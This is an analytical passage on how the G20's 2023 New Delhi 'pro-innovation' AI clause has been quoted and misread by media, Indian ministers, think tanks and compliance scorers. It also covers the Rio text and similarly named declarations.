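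A government could support both the Carolina Principles and the Manchester Compact, because the principles leave room for international discussions and AI that improves itself is a good candidate for a "novel consideration" that existing law does not cover. The politics are harder to reconcile. Burnham wants governments to agree on common safeguards for the companies that develop the most advanced AI, while the ministers in Chapel Hill put national policies first. The G20 has not agreed to any part of the compact, and if Britain keeps the consensus rule in 2027, the United States or any other member could block it.

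## How the phrase has been quoted in debates about AI regulation

People who cite the G20 on AI usually quote only one part of the New Delhi paragraph. In 2023, several news outlets cited the promise of talks on international governance. Indian ministers later cited the pro-innovation clause, although their prime minister had already used its closing words to argue for a global framework.

### Headlines from the summit

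Deccan Herald's headline about a call for global governance was stronger than its article, which opened with leaders stressing "further discussions on international governance" and later quoted the pro-innovation clause in full. Daily Excelsior's *G20 New Delhi Declaration* is a nearly identical report, but its headline accurately described international governance for AI as "in focus".

In *G20 Summit 2023*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Coinspeaker, Rudz (2023) wrongly wrote that the leaders had agreed on "the need to create a proper regulatory framework" for AI. The leaders had only named regulation as one of eleven matters that "must be addressed", without deciding whether anyone should create new rules.

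*G20 declarations for digital privacy and AI regulation*, a blog post by the software company Ground Labs, quotes the clause and adds that the 2019 principles will guide "new global regulation". The leaders reaffirmed those principles but did not connect them to any new regulation.

PYMNTS's *Can world leaders use artificial intelligence for good* did better by presenting the clause alongside Modi's and von der Leyen's calls for further action. However, it called von der Leyen's proposed panel of experts a "regulatory body", which is even further from her proposal than Bloomberg's "oversight body".

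### Did the leaders commit to anything new?

In *New Delhi Declaration*, a column for the Indian newspaper Mint, Matthan read the clause as a change of emphasis. He wrote that other international forums had focused on AI's risks and harms, while the G20 had highlighted its benefits. He called this an "optimistic approach" and wanted to know how it would influence regulation.

Matthan is right about the tone of the opening sentence and the clause. But most of the eleven matters between them are protections, such as privacy and human oversight, and the leaders also listed mitigating risks as an aim. He also made the promise sound firmer than it was by writing that the members would "adopt" a pro-innovation "regulatory approach", when they had promised to "pursue" a "regulatory/governance" one.

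GMF found no new commitments on AI and did not mention the clause. It expected the bigger choices to come later. It thought Brazil and South Africa would probably consider ideas including an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The leaders created neither body at the Rio or Johannesburg summits.

Matthan better describes what the leaders chose to emphasize, and GMF how little they had to do afterwards.

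### How Indian officials have used it

On 12 December 2023, three months after the summit, Modi spoke in New Delhi to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an alliance of governments that works on AI policy. In the English text from PMINDIA, he said that all G20 members had reached an understanding about "the risks associated with the use of AI". This phrase ends the pro-innovation clause, but he left out the earlier words about innovation and maximizing benefits.

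Modi wanted a global framework for the ethical use of AI, with protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools", and wanted countries to finish it within a set time. He compared it to existing agreements and protocols on other international issues. The G20 leaders had agreed to none of this. They had promised to take risks into account, which does not require them to agree on what the risks are.

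On 11 December 2024, members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's Parliament, asked what India was doing with other countries to develop ethical AI governance. In the written reply from the IT ministry (MeitY), *AI Governance and Development* (2024), the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw cited the G20's commitment to a pro-innovation approach that "maximizes the benefits and considers the risks". The paraphrase was fair but already out of date, because G20 leaders had agreed on more cautious wording about limiting risks in Rio three weeks earlier.

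Two days after Vaishnaw's reply, his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, used the same sentence in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha. Dola Sen had asked whether the government planned a dedicated AI regulator and, if not, why not. Prasada's answer, recorded in MeitY's *Dedicated Regulatory Authority for AI* (2024), did not say whether there would be one, so it does not show the government citing the G20 to reject a regulator. Most of the answer describes training schemes, computing power and research projects, and the G20 sentence comes near the end, in a list of India's international activities.

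The week before, Vaishnaw had been asked whether the government planned a law on AI and, if not, why not, a question to which the clause was even more relevant. In his answer, in MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), he pointed to India's existing rules for online platforms and its data protection act, said that AI needed guardrails, and mentioned an advisory group on an "India-specific regulatory AI framework". He did not mention the G20. The ministers thus presented the clause as part of India's diplomacy and did not use it to justify their policy at home.

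In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a 2024 paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu use the phrase as evidence of India's domestic policy. They write that India broadly supports a "pro-innovation" approach, as reflected in a "G20 Ministerial Declaration" from India's presidency. They probably meant the leaders' declaration, since the digital economy ministers' document from Bengaluru does not contain the phrase.

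The declaration is weak evidence of India's own position because every G20 member had to accept the text. Mohanty and Sahu had better evidence in the government's April 2023 statement to Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. They also found that officials disagreed. The IT ministry favoured a "light touch approach", while a member of the prime minister's economic council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention". One official suggested that another agency was responsible for the ministry's short-lived permission requirement of March 2024.

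By December 2025, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, had said the government would avoid new AI laws unless "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). His reason was that India already has many laws.

These few official uses are all Indian, so they don't show how often governments or companies elsewhere have relied on the clause.

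### Readings of the Rio text

The Rio declaration of November 2024 produced a similar split. TV BRICS's *G20 countries support cooperation in regulating AI in the summit's final declaration* presents the declaration as a step towards regulation. The leaders supported cooperation on AI and further discussion of international governance, but they did not agree to regulate AI together.

Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (2024), an entry in a database of digital policy, puts innovation first. It describes a pro-innovation approach "that upholds human rights, transparency, fairness" and several other values. The leaders listed those values separately, as matters that must be addressed. Joining the two makes safeguards part of what "pro-innovation" means, which is a reasonable policy but differs from the leaders' text.

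G20 leaders used the phrase "pro-innovation" at both the 2023 New Delhi summit and the 2024 Rio summit, and the Rio version is more cautious. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, could give readers the impression that the G20 turned towards innovation in 2024. Its one-sentence summary of New Delhi mentions AI serving the good of all humanity, while its summary of Rio mentions governance "conducive to innovation".

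### What the compliance scores measure

The G20 Research Group gave members a perfect score on the sentence about cooperation and governance talks. It did not grade the pro-innovation clause, so the score does not show that members adopted pro-innovation policies.

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. Eighteen members got +1, while Argentina and Mexico got 0 because the analysts found cooperation but not enough action on governance talks. The average was 0.90, or 95 percent when −1 is converted to 0 percent and +1 to 100 percent. Argentina and Mexico rose to +1 in the final report of November 2024, which raised the average to 100 percent.

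Argentina's improvement may partly reflect better research. In the final report, Raina and Batra credit Argentina with joining a group of countries that supports the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, on 2 May 2024. They also credit it with helping to adopt a Council of Europe text on 17 May. Both dates fall within the period the interim report covered, but its entry for Argentina mentions neither action.

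The clause appears as an example in the scoring guidelines, under which a member that pursued an "international pro-innovation regulatory or governance approach" would satisfy both parts of the test. The analysts added the word "international". A government that relaxed its own AI rules to help start-ups would receive no credit for that alone, although it would be following the clause on most readings. A government with very restrictive domestic laws could still get full marks by joining enough international talks. In the interim report, Argentina's support for a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus counted as "strong action" on cooperation.

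### The argument that strict AI laws breach the commitment

Stal (2024), in *AI and the G20*, comes closest to this argument. Stal, then a student at the University of Sheffield, wrote that over-regulation could threaten the pro-innovation approach "which the G20 strives for", and gave the EU's AI Act as an example of costly rules. He did not say that the EU had broken a promise. To reach that conclusion, someone would have to argue as follows:

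1. Every G20 member promised to pursue a pro-innovation approach to AI.
2. A member that acts against this promise breaches it.
3. Strict AI laws hold back innovation.
4. Therefore, a member that passes a strict AI law breaches its promise.

Every G20 member promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation in 2023. The leaders used a weaker verb in Rio and left the clause out in Johannesburg, so anyone who relies on the promise now has to explain why it still counts. The Carolina Principles would be a better source for an argument against new rules, though they also allow rules that fill gaps.

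The declaration is not a treaty, so breaking it could not be a legal breach. Others may fairly criticize governments for breaking political promises, but they would still have to show that this promise excluded strict laws. The EU, for one, accepted the clause while it was negotiating the AI Act.

The claim that strict laws hold back innovation is the hardest to establish. Stal cites estimates that full implementation of the AI Act may cost a developer €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year after that, or €550,000 to €687,000 over five years. That total is 11 to 14 percent of five-year revenue for a company with revenue of €1 million a year, and about 0.01 percent for one with €1 billion a year. This supports Stal's point that heavy rules can favour the largest technology companies, although the AI Act places few requirements on most systems, so many developers would not face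 costs on this scale.

But a strict law may also increase sales. Suppose a testing law costs the makers of diagnostic tools €50 million a year, but makes hospitals confident enough to buy €200 million worth of tools they would otherwise have avoided. The law could still leave the makers with more money and more reason to develop new tools. Judging whether a real law works this way requires evidence about that law.

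The clause does support a narrower complaint. A government that passed an AI law without considering the benefits it would give up would be ignoring its promise to maximize them. A critic could say so without claiming that the G20 opposed strict regulation.

### The argument that the G20 called for global regulation

Rudz and Ground Labs assert a version of this claim without arguing for it. The best case for it from the New Delhi text would be:

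1. The leaders said that regulation "must be addressed" to make AI responsible.
2. They promised to work together on cooperation and on discussions of international governance.
3. International governance includes rules that apply across borders.
4. Therefore, the leaders called for global AI regulation.

The link between governance and rules has some support. Raina and Batra use a definition of international governance under which international institutions "regulate the behaviour of states". The leaders didn't define the term, and governance can also consist of voluntary standards. But even if governance always meant binding rules, the argument would fail, because the leaders promised to discuss international governance, and people can discuss a proposal without supporting it. A government may join talks to shape, delay or prevent the outcome.

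The G20 leaders supported binding rules elsewhere in the declaration when they agreed on them, but the AI paragraph contains no comparable support. On plastic pollution, they welcomed a UN resolution that had set up negotiations on "an international legally binding instrument", with the ambition of finishing it by the end of 2024.

A supporter of the argument could answer that governments would be unlikely to discuss international governance unless they thought some of it was necessary. Some leaders, such as Modi and von der Leyen, clearly thought so, but the joint text did not include the global framework each of them wanted. In December, Modi still described the framework as something countries had to create.

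G20 leaders agreed to discuss the international governance of AI, and some of them wanted global rules.

### Other declarations with the same name

Some confusion about what the G20 agreed may come from the name, because at least four other declarations that deal with AI are also named after New Delhi.

| Declaration | Date | Who adopted or endorsed it | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration | 9 September 2023 | G20 leaders | The pro-innovation clause |
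| GPAI New Delhi Declaration | December 2023 | The 29 members of GPAI | Work towards a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI |
| GPAI New Delhi Declaration 2024 | 2024 | GPAI members | A partnership that brings GPAI and OECD members together |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | February 2026 | 92 countries and international organisations | Voluntary measures and policies that "enable innovation" |
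| BRICS New Delhi Declaration | September 2026 | BRICS, a group of large emerging economies | A broad text covering trade, terrorism and AI, among other subjects |

The first GPAI declaration is the easiest to mistake for a G20 call for global rules. Rediff Money's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) reported its adoption on 13 December, the day after Modi cited the G20's declaration at the same event. A reader who saw reports of both declarations could easily have thought the G20 had agreed to drive a global governance framework.

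Readers could confuse the G20's 2023 declaration with a 2026 declaration that, according to KNN India, has 92 endorsements. Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the 2026 declaration's full name, but MeriTalk shortened it to "the New Delhi Declaration" and quoted its support for "industry-led voluntary measures". The G20 leaders' 2023 paragraph on AI doesn't mention industry-led measures, so anyone who cites "the New Delhi Declaration" for a voluntary approach probably means the 2026 text.

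Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) calls the BRICS text "the New Delhi Declaration", the same short name as the G20 text. India, China and Brazil belong to both groups, so a reference to what they agreed in "the New Delhi Declaration" could mean either text.
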